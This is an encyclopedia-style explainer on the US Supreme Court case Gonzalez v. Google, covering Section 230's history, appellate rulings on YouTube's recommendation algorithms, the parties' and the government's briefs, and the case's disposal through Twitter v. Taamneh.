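# Gonzalez v. Google at the Supreme Court: the grant of review and the briefs

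## How the Supreme Court came to review Section 230

*Gonzalez v. Google LLC* is a United States Supreme Court case about Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. The family of an American student killed by terrorists in Paris sued Google, which owns YouTube, alleging in part that YouTube had recommended the terrorists' videos to its users. Google replied that Section 230 barred the suit, and two lower courts largely agreed. In October 2022 the Supreme Court, which chooses most of its own cases, agreed to hear this one. It had never interpreted Section 230 before (Zehmer and Xenakis, 2022, *Supreme Court Grants Certiorari in Gonzalez v. Google*). After receiving dozens of briefs and hearing argument in February 2023, the justices sent the case back that May without deciding what the section means.

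By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the family accepted that Google is not liable merely for letting ISIS post videos. They still disputed whether it is liable when YouTube picks a video and shows it to a particular user who did not ask for it.

### The killing and the lawsuit

On 13 November 2015, three ISIS gunmen fired on diners at a Paris café and killed Nohemi Gonzalez, a 23-year-old US citizen studying in the city that autumn. Other ISIS teams carried out bombings and shootings across Paris the same day, including the massacre at the Bataclan theatre. ISIS claimed responsibility the next day in a written statement and a YouTube video.

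Her father, Reynaldo Gonzalez, sued Google, Twitter and Facebook in June 2016. More relatives joined in 2017, and from then on Google was the only defendant. They sued under the Antiterrorism Act (ATA), which lets US nationals claim damages for injuries from international terrorism. A 2016 amendment also allows claims against people who aid and abet a terrorist attack by "knowingly providing substantial assistance".

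*Gonzalez v. Google* (2021), the Ninth Circuit's ruling in the case, gives the fullest account of the family's allegations. The family alleged that Google let ISIS use YouTube to recruit and to threaten, reviewed and approved ISIS videos for advertising, and shared the revenue with ISIS. They also alleged that Google's algorithms matched ISIS videos to users based on their viewing history and other information Google had about them. According to the family, two of the twelve Paris attackers had posted links to ISIS recruitment videos on YouTube, and one of the café gunmen had appeared in an ISIS video on the site in March 2014.

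A federal magistrate judge in California dismissed the complaint in 2017, allowed the family to amend it, and dismissed it again in August 2018. Both dismissals came before the parties exchanged evidence, so the courts had to take the family's factual claims as true, and nobody has tested at trial whether YouTube's recommendations helped ISIS recruit anyone.

### Publishers, distributors and the words of the statute

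Section 230 is much easier to understand in light of the libel law that preceded it. Under publisher liability, a newspaper that prints someone else's defamatory letter is liable much as if it had written the letter, and the victim need not prove that the editors knew it was false. A bookshop or library faces only distributor liability, which applies if it knew, or had reason to know, of the defamatory statement. Knowledge was also at issue in a criminal case that Slate's *Gonzalez v. Google* (2022) retells. A Los Angeles bookseller was sentenced to 30 days in jail for stocking an obscene novel, under an ordinance that applied even to sellers who had not read the book. The Supreme Court held that the ordinance violated the First Amendment.

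In the 1990s courts had to decide whether an online service was a publisher or a distributor of the material it carried. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991) a federal court in New York treated CompuServe as a distributor of an outside newsletter. CompuServe won because it did not review the newsletter before publication and had no reason to know of the libel in it. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) a New York state court held that Prodigy was a publisher, liable for a defamatory message it had failed to delete, because it deleted other messages for offensiveness and bad taste. Together, the two rulings meant that a service that moderated its boards took on more legal risk than one that did not.

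Congress responded within a year. Under Section 230(c)(1), no "provider or user of an interactive computer service" (a category that takes in websites, search engines and social media) "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that comes from "another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone responsible, in whole or in part, for creating or developing the information. In the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, a defendant who invokes the provision has to show three things:

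1. It provides or uses an interactive computer service. Nobody disputed this for Google.
2. The plaintiff's claim treats it as a publisher or speaker. The test is whether the duty that the defendant supposedly broke derives from its status or conduct as a publisher.
3. The information came from somebody else. A service fails here if it helped to create or develop the material, which in practice means that it contributed to what makes the material unlawful.

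The statute does not mention distributors, but in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the first major appeals ruling on the section, the Fourth Circuit held that its protection covers distributor liability too. The court reasoned that distributor liability is one kind of publisher liability, because a service that receives a complaint must decide whether to keep the item up or take it down, and that is a publisher's decision. The court also worried that if every complaint created a risk of liability, services would delete whatever anyone complained about. Other courts followed *Zeran*, so a service could keep its protection even after someone told it that a post was defamatory.

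### Recommendations in the appeals courts

Two rulings from 2019 set up the conflict over recommendations. In *Force v. Facebook*, victims of Hamas attacks in Israel and their relatives argued that Facebook had steered users towards Hamas material and had suggested Hamas supporters as "friends". The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held by two votes to one that Section 230 protected Facebook. The majority reasoned that arranging and distributing other people's material always forms connections, and that websites have always decided where items appear and who sees them. It also reasoned that if matching content to readers forfeited the protection, organising a page at all might forfeit it too.

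Chief Judge Robert Katzmann dissented on this point, and the later case draws heavily on his dissent. He argued that when Facebook makes a suggestion, it conveys its own message that the particular user will like what it suggests. He also argued that friend suggestions build real-world social networks, which is not publishing in the ordinary sense. In his reading, the statute bars treating a service as *the* publisher of particular information from someone else, but does not cover everything publishing companies do. He acknowledged that the text was broader than the problem that prompted it, writing that Congress "grabbed a bazooka to swat the Stratton-Oakmont fly".

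In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group*, Wesley Greer asked on a message board called Experience Project where he could find heroin. The site used machine learning to recommend groups to its users, and it emailed Greer when another user replied. Greer bought heroin from that user and died because it contained fentanyl. His mother sued the site's operator and lost. The Ninth Circuit held that recommendations and notifications are "tools meant to facilitate the communication and content of others," not content themselves. In 2020, the Supreme Court declined to hear either case.

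The Ninth Circuit panel that heard the Gonzalez appeal therefore already had a precedent to follow. Judge Morgan Christen, writing for the majority in June 2021, found nothing to distinguish YouTube's algorithms from the ones in *Dyroff*. She reasoned that YouTube's algorithms treated ISIS videos like any others and, like a search engine, selected content in response to user input, which here was a viewing history instead of a typed query. She contrasted YouTube with Roommates.com, a flat-sharing site that had lost its protection in 2008 for prompting illegal content. It had required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and then to choose flatmates by the same criteria. YouTube had not prompted ISIS to post anything, and its policies forbade the videos.

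Section 230 did not bar the claims about advertising money, since Google could have stopped paying ISIS without changing any videos. But those claims failed under the ATA itself.

Judge Marsha Berzon joined Christen's opinion in full but thought the result was wrong. She wrote that newspapers never chose which articles to send each reader by guessing at that reader's tastes, and that an algorithm that does so resembles "a direct marketer, matchmaker, or recruiter" more than a publisher. But *Dyroff* bound her, so she asked the full court to reconsider it.

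Her objection concerns the second element of the defence, where the majority's reasoning is least developed. In discussing whether the claims treated Google as a publisher, Christen writes mostly about Google allowing ISIS to post. Christen addresses the algorithms under the third element, which asks whether Google helped to create the content. One can agree that recommending a video does not create it and still doubt that recommending it is publishing. The majority relied on *Dyroff* and *Force* to conclude that it is.

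Judge Ronald Gould dissented and attached Katzmann's whole opinion to his own. He pointed out that someone who plays an Elvis Presley song on YouTube gets a queue of similar songs, and that someone who plays a video of an ISIS massacre likewise gets more massacre videos. He proposed that an algorithm stops being neutral when the service knowingly amplifies a message meant to recruit people for a criminal purpose, and the spread of that message materially contributes to a cause likely to do grave harm. Berzon disagreed, replying that the subject of a video can't determine whether the service that shows it is acting as a publisher, and that selling heroin is also a crime that kills people. Her reply seems right as a reading of *Dyroff*. Both judges wanted to narrow the protection, but they disagreed about where its limits should be.

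So two of the three judges thought that Section 230, properly read, did not protect targeted recommendations, and the family lost anyway. In January 2022 the full Ninth Circuit (2022) declined to rehear the case. (*Dyroff* still binds that court. In a 2026 case against Meta, as the Daily Journal reported, Berzon again concurred because precedent required it and again said that the precedent was wrong.)

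### Justice Thomas looks for a case

While the family's appeal was pending, Justice Clarence Thomas began to write about Section 230. He wrote three opinions about it between 2020 and 2022, each in a case where the Court was not going to rule on the section. No other justice joined these opinions, and they have no legal force.

The first, and the fullest on Section 230 itself, came in October 2020 in *Malwarebytes v. Enigma Software*, a dispute between two security-software companies over a separate part of Section 230 that protects filtering tools. Thomas agreed that the Court should not take the case and then turned to (c)(1). He argued that its text stops courts from treating a service as a publisher or speaker but may leave distributor liability intact. He noted that the *Stratton Oakmont* court had used "publisher" and "distributor" as separate terms only a year before Congress acted.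 Elsewhere in the same 1996 Act, Congress made it an offence to knowingly display obscene material to children, even when a third party had created it. That is a form of distributor liability, and Thomas thought it would be odd for Congress to implicitly abolish such liability in the same Act that expressly imposed it. He also argued that if Congress had wanted to end both kinds of liability, it could have said so directly, as it did in the neighbouring provision that no provider "shall be held liable" for removing objectionable material in good faith.

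If Thomas is right, *Zeran* was wrongly decided, and a service that knows about an unlawful post could face a lawsuit for leaving it up. His second complaint, which matters more for recommendations, was that courts had stretched the section to protect companies from claims about their own conduct, including claims that a product's design was defective. Narrowing the protection would let plaintiffs try to prove their claims, but would not by itself make the companies liable.

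*Justice Thomas Writes in Favor of a Narrow Reading*, posted the same day on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, read him as open to materially more liability for libels that users post. Others objected to his writing the statement at all. Goldman, in *Justice Thomas Writes a Misguided Anti-Section 230 Statement*, complained that Thomas slid between different parts of the section and wrote without briefs on the subject. TechFreedom, a think tank that had filed a brief in the case, said that his statement largely paralleled arguments the Trump administration had made all year. The complaint about briefing is fair, and Thomas had conceded it when he wrote that the Court need not settle the meaning of Section 230 without full argument, but should do so in an appropriate case.

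In his second opinion, in *Biden v. Knight First Amendment Institute* (April 2021), Thomas wrote about the power of a few private companies to shut people out. A lower court had held that President Trump violated the First Amendment by blocking critics on Twitter, and the Supreme Court vacated that ruling because Trump had left office. Thomas agreed with that decision, but he also suggested that legislatures might regulate large platforms as common carriers, like telephone companies, or as places open to the public. Section 230 was a minor part of the opinion. He observed that platforms had immunity without the duties that common carriers bear, and that some commentators thought the section might be unconstitutional where it overrides state laws protecting users' speech. He did not discuss distributor liability. His concern had shifted since 2020 from services escaping responsibility for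 harmful material they leave up to services taking too much down.

Thomas returned to the first theme in *Doe v. Facebook* in March 2022. The plaintiff alleged that a sexual predator had used Facebook to lure her into sex trafficking when she was 15. The Texas Supreme Court let her claim under a state trafficking statute proceed but held that Section 230 barred her other claims. Thomas found it hard to see why a rule against strict liability for other people's content should protect Facebook from liability for its own "acts and omissions". He agreed that the Court should decline the case because the Texas litigation was not over, but he again asked it to settle the scope of Section 230 in a suitable case if Congress did not. In *Justice Thomas Really, REALLY Wants Section 230 Repealed*, Goldman (2022) wrote that he had hoped Thomas's statements would stop once a particular law clerk left,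 but they had continued.

Justice Thomas never listed what would make a case appropriate, but his reasons for passing over *Malwarebytes* and *Doe* give some idea. *Malwarebytes* concerned a provision of Section 230 other than (c)(1), and *Doe* had no final judgment. The *Gonzalez* ruling was final and concerned (c)(1).

### The petition and the grant

The family's lawyers, Altman, Weininger and colleagues, filed their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* on 4 April 2022, four weeks after *Doe*. They quoted Thomas's call for an appropriate case and added, "This is that case." They asked the Court one question, whether Section 230(c)(1) protects services when they "make targeted recommendations" of other people's information, or limits their liability only when they perform "traditional editorial functions (such as deciding whether to display or withdraw)".

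The petition had an obvious weakness. The Supreme Court mostly takes cases in which appeals courts have reached conflicting results, and here they had not. Every appeals court to rule on recommendations had protected them. Altman and colleagues conceded as much, and counted individual judges instead:

| View of the judge | Judges |
|---|---|
| Section 230 protects recommendations | Droney and Sullivan (*Force*); Nelson, Rawlinson and Bea (*Dyroff*) |
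| It does not protect recommendations as such | Katzmann (*Force*); Berzon and Gould (*Gonzalez*) |
| *Dyroff* settles the matter for the Ninth Circuit | Christen (*Gonzalez*) |

The judges had split five to three, with one bound by precedent, which is a substantial disagreement. The lawyers added that the courts were not in conflict partly by luck. *Dyroff* and *Gonzalez* had been pending in the Ninth Circuit at the same time, and if the *Gonzalez* panel had ruled first, Berzon and Gould would presumably have set the precedent and Google would have asked for review instead. This is speculative, but it follows from what the two judges wrote.

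They also tried to show an ordinary conflict between appeals courts. They said six other appeals courts limit Section 230 to traditional editorial functions, such as deciding whether to publish, withdraw, postpone or alter content, and that recommending is not on that list. This argument was less convincing, because cases about other conduct don't show how those six courts would treat a recommendation. The operator in *Dyroff* had already replied that those cases merely happened to involve editorial decisions, and Facebook had argued in *Force* that promoting and suggesting content are editorial functions too.

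On the merits, the petition challenged the Ninth Circuit's reliance on neutrality. If recommending counts as publishing, the petitioners' lawyers argued, then Section 230 protects biased recommendations as fully as even-handed ones, because publishers are free to favour some content over other content. If it doesn't, neutrality can't bring it within the section. They also rejected the comparison with search engines, arguing that a search engine gives people what they ask for, whereas a recommendation is something the company wants them to see. To show how widespread the practice was, they cited an analysis that attributed 70% of the time users spend on YouTube to its recommendations.

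Google obtained two extra months to respond and opposed review on 5 July. According to *Google Opposes Cert For Question Of CDA Immunity For Online Content Suggestions* (Mealey's, 2022), Google argued that the family had shown no conflict among the appeals courts that would justify review. This was a strong argument by the Court's usual standards, since the petition had conceded most of it. The family replied on 19 July.

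The Court agreed to hear the case on 3 October 2022, with the docket entry "Petition GRANTED" (*Reynaldo Gonzalez, et al., Petitioners v. Google LLC*, 2022). The same day it took *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a companion case about an ISIS attack in Istanbul, which raised the separate question of whether the platforms had aided and abetted terrorism.

Observers had not expected the Court to take the case. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *At the Supreme Court, the makings of a historic term* called the grant "something of a surprise", since the justices usually wait for lower courts to disagree. The law firm Steptoe stressed that there was no split between the circuits or even within one. Steptoe was right about the outcomes, but gave little weight to the fact that two of the three judges on the panel rejected the reading of Section 230 they had to apply.

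Thomas had twice asked for a suitable case, in *Malwarebytes* and in *Doe*, and the family's lawyers offered theirs as one. Granting review takes four votes, and the Court published neither the votes nor its reasons, so his influence on the decision is unknown. The petition also matched only part of what he had written. It argued that YouTube's recommendations are YouTube's own conduct, which fits his objection in *Doe* well. But his main argument in 2020 was that a service might be liable for hosting material it knows to be unlawful, and the family had given up any challenge to hosting. The question that the Court accepted did not mention distributors, and the family's lawyers reworded it before filing their main brief.

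## The family's brief and Google's answer

The family's lawyers, Schnapper, Tolchin and Altman, changed the question in their main brief, *Brief for Petitioners*, filed on 30 November 2022. The question in the petition had been whether Section 230 protects targeted recommendations or only "traditional editorial functions". The lawyers now asked "under what circumstances" the section protects a recommendation of someone else's content, and answered that it depends on how the service makes the recommendation. On this view, Google could have the claim dismissed at the outset only if every kind of recommendation qualified for protection.

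A new appeals ruling explains much of the change. The Fourth Circuit decided *Henderson v. Source for Public Data* a month after the Supreme Court granted review. The plaintiffs alleged that a company that sold background reports had not given them the reports and statements of rights that federal law requires. The Fourth Circuit held that a claim treats a defendant as a publisher only if it would make the defendant liable for communicating information to others and that liability rests on something improper in the information's content. The family's lawyers adopted this test. Schnapper, Tolchin and Altman (2023) later explained in *Reply Brief for Petitioners* that the courts had offered only two readings when they wrote the petition, and that they had argued for the narrower one.

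The R Street Institute (2023), a free-market think tank, told the Court that the old theory and the new one were "mutually incompatible". That seems too strong, since the lawyers kept a version of the old argument as a fallback, and litigants often argue in the alternative. But the justices had agreed to decide a question about editorial functions and now had to consider a test, four weeks old, from a dispute about background reports.

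In a footnote, the lawyers also put aside the issue that had first drawn Justice Thomas to Section 230. They wrote that whether the section leaves distributor liability intact was "not within the scope of the question presented". Thomas's argument would also have been hard to combine with the definition of "publisher" they went on to adopt. Under that definition, anyone who communicates a libel to another person has published it, including a bookshop that sells a libellous book. The Fourth Circuit had reasoned similarly in *Zeran* when it extended Section 230's protection to distributors.

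### Recommending and publishing

Schnapper and colleagues argued that Congress used "publisher" in its libel-law sense, not its everyday sense of a company whose business is publishing. In libel law, a person publishes a statement by communicating it to anyone other than its target, even one person who overhears it. Congress was responding to a libel case, and it paired "publisher" with "speaker", as courts do when they want to cover both written and spoken defamation.

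The lawyers applied this to the email in *Dyroff*, which gave Wesley Greer links to an update to his question about heroin. They argued that the site published the email by sending it, but not the update, which Greer had to click to read. If the update had libelled someone, that person could not have proved its publication by producing the email. They concluded that a claim about the site's invitation to read the update does not treat the site as the update's publisher.

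The family's lawyers accepted that if YouTube sends a viewer a video and the plaintiff complains of harm from its content, the claim treats YouTube as a publisher, and YouTube is protected. Their distinction therefore helps the family's claims about emails and thumbnails, but not about autoplay, where YouTube starts the next video.

The family also argued, in the alternative, that recommending isn't publishing even in the everyday sense. A justice who praises John Grisham's latest novel does not become its publisher. Suppose YouTube posted a glowing review of an ISIS video that was available only on Vimeo. Nobody would say YouTube had published the video by reviewing it, and it is hard to see why that should change if ISIS later uploaded the same video to YouTube. This is probably the best example in the brief, because it separates recommending from hosting. But YouTube mostly puts thumbnails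 in a list rather than writing reviews, and that looks more like an editor choosing what goes on the front page.

Google relied on that resemblance in its answer, filed on 12 January 2023. Its lawyers took "publisher" in the everyday sense and argued that selecting, arranging and grouping other people's work is what publishers do. They accepted that a magazine does not act as a publisher when it hires or fires editors. But they argued that the family, in faulting YouTube for making ISIS videos "easier to locate", was objecting to how YouTube disseminated ISIS's speech.

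Schnapper and the family's other lawyers replied that helping someone find a libel has never counted as publishing it. They added that Google's reading of the section would protect a site that drew up its own list of ISIS recruiting videos. Google had already accepted that its reading covered the *Dyroff* email. The family's lawyers acknowledged that there might be "little practical difference" between the two sides' definitions of publishing if Google had limited the term to displaying other people's videos and text.

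Google made another textual argument that the family's lawyers never answered. The statute's definition of an interactive computer service includes an "access software provider", meaning a provider of tools that, for example, "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" or "organize" it. Google argued that Congress would hardly have described protected services by these activities and then withdrawn protection from services that engage in them. When Schnapper and colleagues quoted the definition in the family's main brief, they replaced "access software provider" with an ellipsis. The definition suggests that Congress had in mind services that choose and sort material, as well as ones that store it and deliver it on request. It does not settle what publishing means, because a service that meets the definition must still show that the claim treats it as a publisher.

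Google also argued that Congress had ratified the broad reading by leaving it in place when it amended the section over the years. The family's lawyers replied that the Supreme Court does not treat occasional amendments as approval of earlier rulings, let alone those of lower courts. They also pointed out that the passage Google quoted from *Zeran* does not mention helping users to find videos, and that Google had left out the phrase that introduces it, "traditional editorial functions". The dates also support the family. Congress may have accepted *Zeran*, but it last amended the section in 2018, to allow some sex-trafficking claims, so it can't have ratified the Second and Ninth Circuits' rulings on recommendations in *Force* and *Dyroff*, which came in 2019.

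### Links, notifications and lists

The family's lawyers also argued that part of a YouTube recommendation comes from YouTube itself rather than from "another information content provider". A thumbnail is typically a still from the video with a link attached. The link contains a URL, the address of the file, which YouTube's server creates. Schnapper and colleagues compared the URL to a phone number or a book's classification in a library, which is information whether or not the viewer sees it. They said the same of notifications that somebody has posted something new, and of labels such as "trending" or "you might like".

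The family argued that it made no difference that YouTube's algorithms treated all videos alike, because information that a company produces even-handedly is still its own. The Ninth Circuit had relied heavily on neutrality, and the family's lawyers noted in February that Google did not seem to defend that part of the court's reasoning.

The URL argument appeared to spare search engines, because someone who searches Google for funny cat videos gets addresses that other websites created. But someone who types the same words into YouTube's search box gets addresses that YouTube created, as the family's lawyers themselves pointed out. Applied consistently, the argument would leave unprotected the links in YouTube's own search results and the links most websites use between their own pages, so it has very little to do with recommending.

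Google answered that nobody was suing over the content of a URL, a string of characters that is not wrongful in itself, and that the *Dyroff* email had likewise "added nothing tortious in its own right". Schnapper and colleagues replied that the wrong lay in giving the address to a potential recruit, much as it would be wrong to give him the phone number of ISIS's leader. The comparison shows that an address can be useful to a terrorist, but a link to an ISIS video is dangerous only because of the video, so it is hard to describe the claim without referring to ISIS's content. That is awkward for lawyers who had adopted *Henderson*, where the content of the information decides whether a claim treats the defendant as a publisher. The US government, which supported the family in part, also rejected the URL argument.

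The lawyers made the point better in their reply brief. They argued that if YouTube compiles a list of ISIS videos, the list is YouTube's own information even when every word in it comes from someone else, because only YouTube supplies the information about which videos are available there. They compared this to copyright law, where someone who selects and arranges public facts in an original way can own the copyright in the compilation. On this argument, YouTube's contribution is its choice of videos, which is what the family objected to. But a page of Google search results is also a selected and ordered list, and the lawyers said elsewhere in the brief that search results usually consist entirely of other people's material. They did not explain how both claims could be true.

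### Requested and unrequested material

On autoplay, the family's lawyers relied on the rest of the definition of an interactive computer service, which requires a system that gives multiple users access "to a computer server". They argued that a server is a computer that finds and sends a file when a user's device requests it. When a computer sends people things they did not request, they said, it is not acting as a server, so its owner is not then acting as a provider of an interactive computer service. They cited Congress's stated policy of maximising "user control" over the information that people receive.

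The family did not deny that YouTube is an interactive computer service in general. In their reply brief, they compared it to a waiter, who has that occupation all week but acts as a waiter only at work.

On this theory, search results keep their protection because the user typed a query, but the "Up next" list loses it because the viewer asked for one video and YouTube added the others. The Ninth Circuit had treated a viewing history as another kind of query. Schnapper and colleagues answered that people who have watched something have not thereby asked for more of it, which is right in ordinary English. But services use many signals that are harder to classify. The Congressional Research Service's *Liability for Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023) separated inputs that a user gives directly, such as a search term or a decision to follow an account, from inputs that services derive from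 behaviour or from trends across the site. A person who follows an account has asked for something, but not for any particular post.

The request test and the URL test also draw the line in different places:

| What the viewer gets | Did the viewer ask for it? | Who created the link? |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search results | Yes | Usually another website |
| Results from YouTube's own search box | Yes | YouTube |
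| "Up next" thumbnails | No, according to the family | YouTube |
| The next video, through autoplay | No | No link is needed |

Google replied that there was "no meaningful textual or technological distinction" between search and recommendation. When someone opens a YouTube page, the browser requests the whole page and the server sends it with the recommendations included, so in Google's view the viewer did ask for them.

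The family's lawyers called this a factual dispute. They said it seemed unlikely that YouTube's pages existed before anyone requested them, since YouTube tailors them to the viewer and even to the time of day. They accepted that if the pages did already exist, YouTube would be sending viewers only what they had requested. Under this argument, a company's legal protection would depend on whether its computers assembled a page shortly before or shortly after someone opened it. That is a strange basis for liability, and search engines also assemble pages in response to queries.

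Schnapper and colleagues made a stronger argument with a hypothetical in which YouTube, for one day, ignored users' requests and instead showed tens of millions of them a defamatory video made by someone else. If Section 230 covers unrequested material, they argued, it would protect YouTube even then. That is an unattractive result, though the example differs greatly from a list of suggestions beside a video.

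### Google's warnings

Google predicted that after a ruling for the family, some services would remove anything that might bring a lawsuit, while others would stop looking at what their users post so that nobody could prove they knew about it. Services had faced the same dilemma after *Cubby* and *Stratton Oakmont*.

Mass removal is the less convincing half of the prediction. The family's argument left hosting protected, so a company worried about liability could keep a video up and stop recommending it. The family's lawyers noted that Facebook had done this with Russian state media after the invasion of Ukraine. Still, by the family's own 70% figure, a video that YouTube stops recommending could lose much of its audience. And if the URL argument succeeded, YouTube also could not link to the video from its own search results without risking liability.

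Whether services would choose wilful blindness depends on the law people sue under. The ATA requires a defendant to have knowingly assisted terrorism, so a company that never reviews its content is harder to sue under it. In a negligence claim, failing to review content may be what makes the company liable. The family's lawyers suggested that a website could recommend only as many videos as it can review. That would work for some sites, but their reviewers would then acquire the knowledge that an ATA plaintiff has to prove, so Google's worry has some force.

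The family's lawyers also accused Google of conflating different uses of algorithms. They quoted Google's sentence that recommendation algorithms make it possible to find needles in "humanity's largest haystack" and inserted a question in brackets, asking who was using the algorithms and how. They said Google had not claimed that YouTube could not survive without autoplay. This is a fair reply to the broadest warnings, but it helps only if the family's theories do not also apply to search, and the URL and list arguments make that doubtful.

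Neither side had much evidence for its claims about consequences. The family's lawyers pointed out that dissenting judges had expected the 2008 Roommates.com ruling to cause disruption, which never came. But that case was about one site's compulsory questions, while recommendations are nearly everywhere online. The lawyers also cited a man who murdered eight people on a New York bike path and said that Islamic State videos on his phone had inspired him. They offered this as an example of the harm that recommendations cause, but it does not show that any service recommended the videos to him. Outside briefs on both sides covered the consequences at greater length.

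In its reply brief of 7 February 2023, the family asked the Court to vacate the Ninth Circuit's ruling and send the case back, so that the lower courts could establish what YouTube's practices had been before the Paris attacks. This was less than the reversal it had requested in November. The family also asked the justices not to make a special rule for recommendations, because the word covers some practices that Section 230 protects. It blamed Google for the lack of facts, since Google had moved to dismiss the case without offering evidence. That argument has some merit, because the defendant has to establish a Section 230 defence. But the family was by then on its third amended complaint, and could have described YouTube's recommendations in more detail.

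At oral argument on 21 February, Justices Samuel Alito and Ketanji Brown Jackson each told Eric Schnapper, the law professor who argued for the family, that his position confused them. Thomas pressed him on how an algorithm that treats ISIS videos and cooking videos the same way could be at fault. *Supreme Court Wisely Declines to Rewrite Section 230*, from the think tank TechFreedom, interprets Thomas's questions as a sign that he saw the law very differently after both sides had briefed it.

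### The way out through *Taamneh*

Google had also argued that the justices could avoid the Section 230 question, because if they ruled for Twitter in *Taamneh*, the Gonzalez family's claims would fail whatever Section 230 meant. The Ninth Circuit had decided *Gonzalez* and *Taamneh* in a single opinion in 2021, and the two families made nearly the same accusations. The trial judge in *Taamneh* had not ruled on Section 230, so that appeal concerned only whether Twitter, Facebook and Google had aided and abetted terrorism under the ATA.

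On 18 May 2023, the Court ruled unanimously for Twitter in an opinion by Thomas. According to the official summary in Justia's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in the Istanbul nightclub attack had adequately alleged that ISIS committed a wrong and that the companies knew they were playing some role in its enterprise. But the ATA also requires knowing and substantial help with an act of terrorism, amounting to conscious and culpable participation. The family did not allege that ISIS had planned the attack on the platforms or that the companies had given ISIS special treatment. The recommendation algorithms were "merely part of the infrastructure" that filters all content, and the parties had presented them as working the same way regardless of the content. The family's remaining complaint was mostly that the companies had failed to remove ISIS. The Court held that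 liability for such inaction requires a strong showing of both assistance and knowledge, and it worried that the family's theory would make the companies liable for every ISIS attack anywhere. A separate claim that Google had shared advertising revenue with ISIS failed partly because the complaint gave no amounts.

The Gonzalez family's lawyers may well have been right that even-handed algorithms have no special status under Section 230, but under a different law, even-handedness counted heavily against the claim that the companies had chosen to help ISIS. Jackson joined the opinion and added that it was "narrow in important respects", since other allegations and evidence might lead to a different result.

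The Court resolved *Gonzalez* the same day in a three-page unsigned opinion. *Supreme Court rules Twitter not liable for ISIS content* reported that, according to the justices, "much (if not all)" of the complaint seemed to fail, either under *Taamneh* or under parts of the Ninth Circuit's ruling that the family had not challenged, including the rejection of its claims about advertising money. The Court therefore declined to interpret Section 230. It vacated the Ninth Circuit's judgment and sent the case back to be reconsidered in light of *Taamneh*. The family had requested this order in its reply brief, but the Court's reason for granting it left the family with almost nothing to litigate.

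## The US government's brief and its later influence

The US government sided with Google on hosting videos and with the family on recommending them. In the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae in Support of Vacatur*, filed on 7 December 2022, it asked the justices to vacate the Ninth Circuit's judgment and send the case back, but did not say that the family should win. (An amicus files an argument without being a party to the case.) The government also argued that an overly broad reading of Section 230 would undermine the enforcement of other federal laws by agencies and private plaintiffs.

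### Hosting and recommending as separate acts

Like the family, the government gave "publisher" the broad meaning it has in libel law. It then asked what a defendant would have to do to avoid liability. If the defendant would have to remove or refuse other people's material, the claim treats the defendant as a publisher and Section 230 bars it. The section does not apply to a claim about something else the defendant did, even if the claim could not exist without other people's speech.

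The Department of Justice gave several examples of claims that Section 230 should not bar. A customer could sue an online marketplace over a defective product even if an outside retailer wrote the listing. A business could sue a review site for manipulating customers' reviews to extort money from it. Roommates.com could be sued over its compulsory questions, but not over what users chose to write in an open comments box.

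Under the government's approach, Section 230 protects YouTube when it fails to remove ISIS videos, whether or not it knew about them, but recommending the videos is a further act. The government borrowed Katzmann's argument from *Force* that a recommendation conveys the site's own message. It added that the recommendations are tied to YouTube's own design choices, because YouTube designed the algorithms that determine who sees what. The speech argument and the design argument later developed separately in the courts.

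The government argued that recommending a video does not make YouTube its creator. ISIS had finished and posted the videos before any algorithm picked them. If organising or displaying material counted as developing it, a chatroom with topic headings would share responsibility for every post, and Section 230 would be "a dead letter". A service that counts as a creator of a video loses its protection for hosting it as well as for recommending it. The government therefore agreed with the Ninth Circuit that YouTube had not created the videos, but thought this did not settle whether the claim treated YouTube as a publisher. Judge Berzon had raised the same objection.

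### The same video in five places

Suppose that an ISIS supporter uploads a recruiting video and the victim of a later attack sues YouTube. The government's position gives these results:

| How the viewer comes across the video | Does Section 230 bar the claim? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It is on YouTube and the viewer finds it | Yes | The claim faults YouTube for not removing it |
| YouTube puts it on the viewer's homepage with the words "You should watch this" | No, if the claim is about the message | The message comes from YouTube |
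| YouTube lists it under "Up next" | No, if the claim is about the recommendation | YouTube implicitly tells the viewer that she will like it |
| It appears in the viewer's search results | No direct answer | The government discussed only whether search makes a site the creator |
| YouTube sends it to subscribers of the channel that posted it | Yes | The subscribers asked for the channel's videos, so this is no different from hosting |

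If YouTube writes an explicit message recommending a video, those words are not information from "another information content provider". It is harder to extend that reasoning to a thumbnail in a sidebar. The Department of Justice argued that the effect is the same, because YouTube has chosen a video that the viewer "did not ask to see" and thereby tells her that it will interest her. That fairly describes what the software predicts, but a prediction that someone will like an ISIS video may be accurate, and it is not obviously what causes the harm. The family's complaint was that YouTube put the video in front of a potential recruit, which fits the argument about conduct better than the argument about an implied message.

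On search, the government noted that appeals courts have consistently refused to treat a site as the creator of material that its search tool finds. That point concerns only who created the material, and the government had just faulted the Ninth Circuit for considering only that question. The government never said whether putting a video at the top of the results also conveys a message from YouTube. The phrase about what the viewer did not ask to see suggests that search results are protected. Yet the government also rejected the family's theory that YouTube stops acting as an interactive computer service when it sends people things they have not requested, reasoning that opening the site or app already gives the user access to YouTube's server. The two positions are compatible, since a request could affect whether YouTube is conveying a message without affecting what kind of service it is,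 but the government did not explain this.

Autoplay and "trending" lists, both common features, are also hard to classify. The government mentioned autoplay when it described the "Up next" list but did not analyse it separately. Compared with suggesting a video, starting one looks much more like publishing it. A "trending" list is shown to everyone, so it carries no message about what a particular viewer will like.

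### What a plaintiff would still have to prove

The government limited its position by saying that YouTube would keep its protection for hosting a video even if it recommended that video. A court deciding whether the recommendation broke the law would also have to treat the video as if it were on someone else's site, as in the family's Vimeo example. The court could consider what ISIS said in the video, but it could not count YouTube's storage of the video, or its failure to remove it, as help to ISIS.

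This would make the claim hard to prove. The plaintiff would have to show that the suggestion helped ISIS beyond the help ISIS got from having the video on YouTube at all. A jury would have to separate the two effects, even though the suggestion is only one click from the video.

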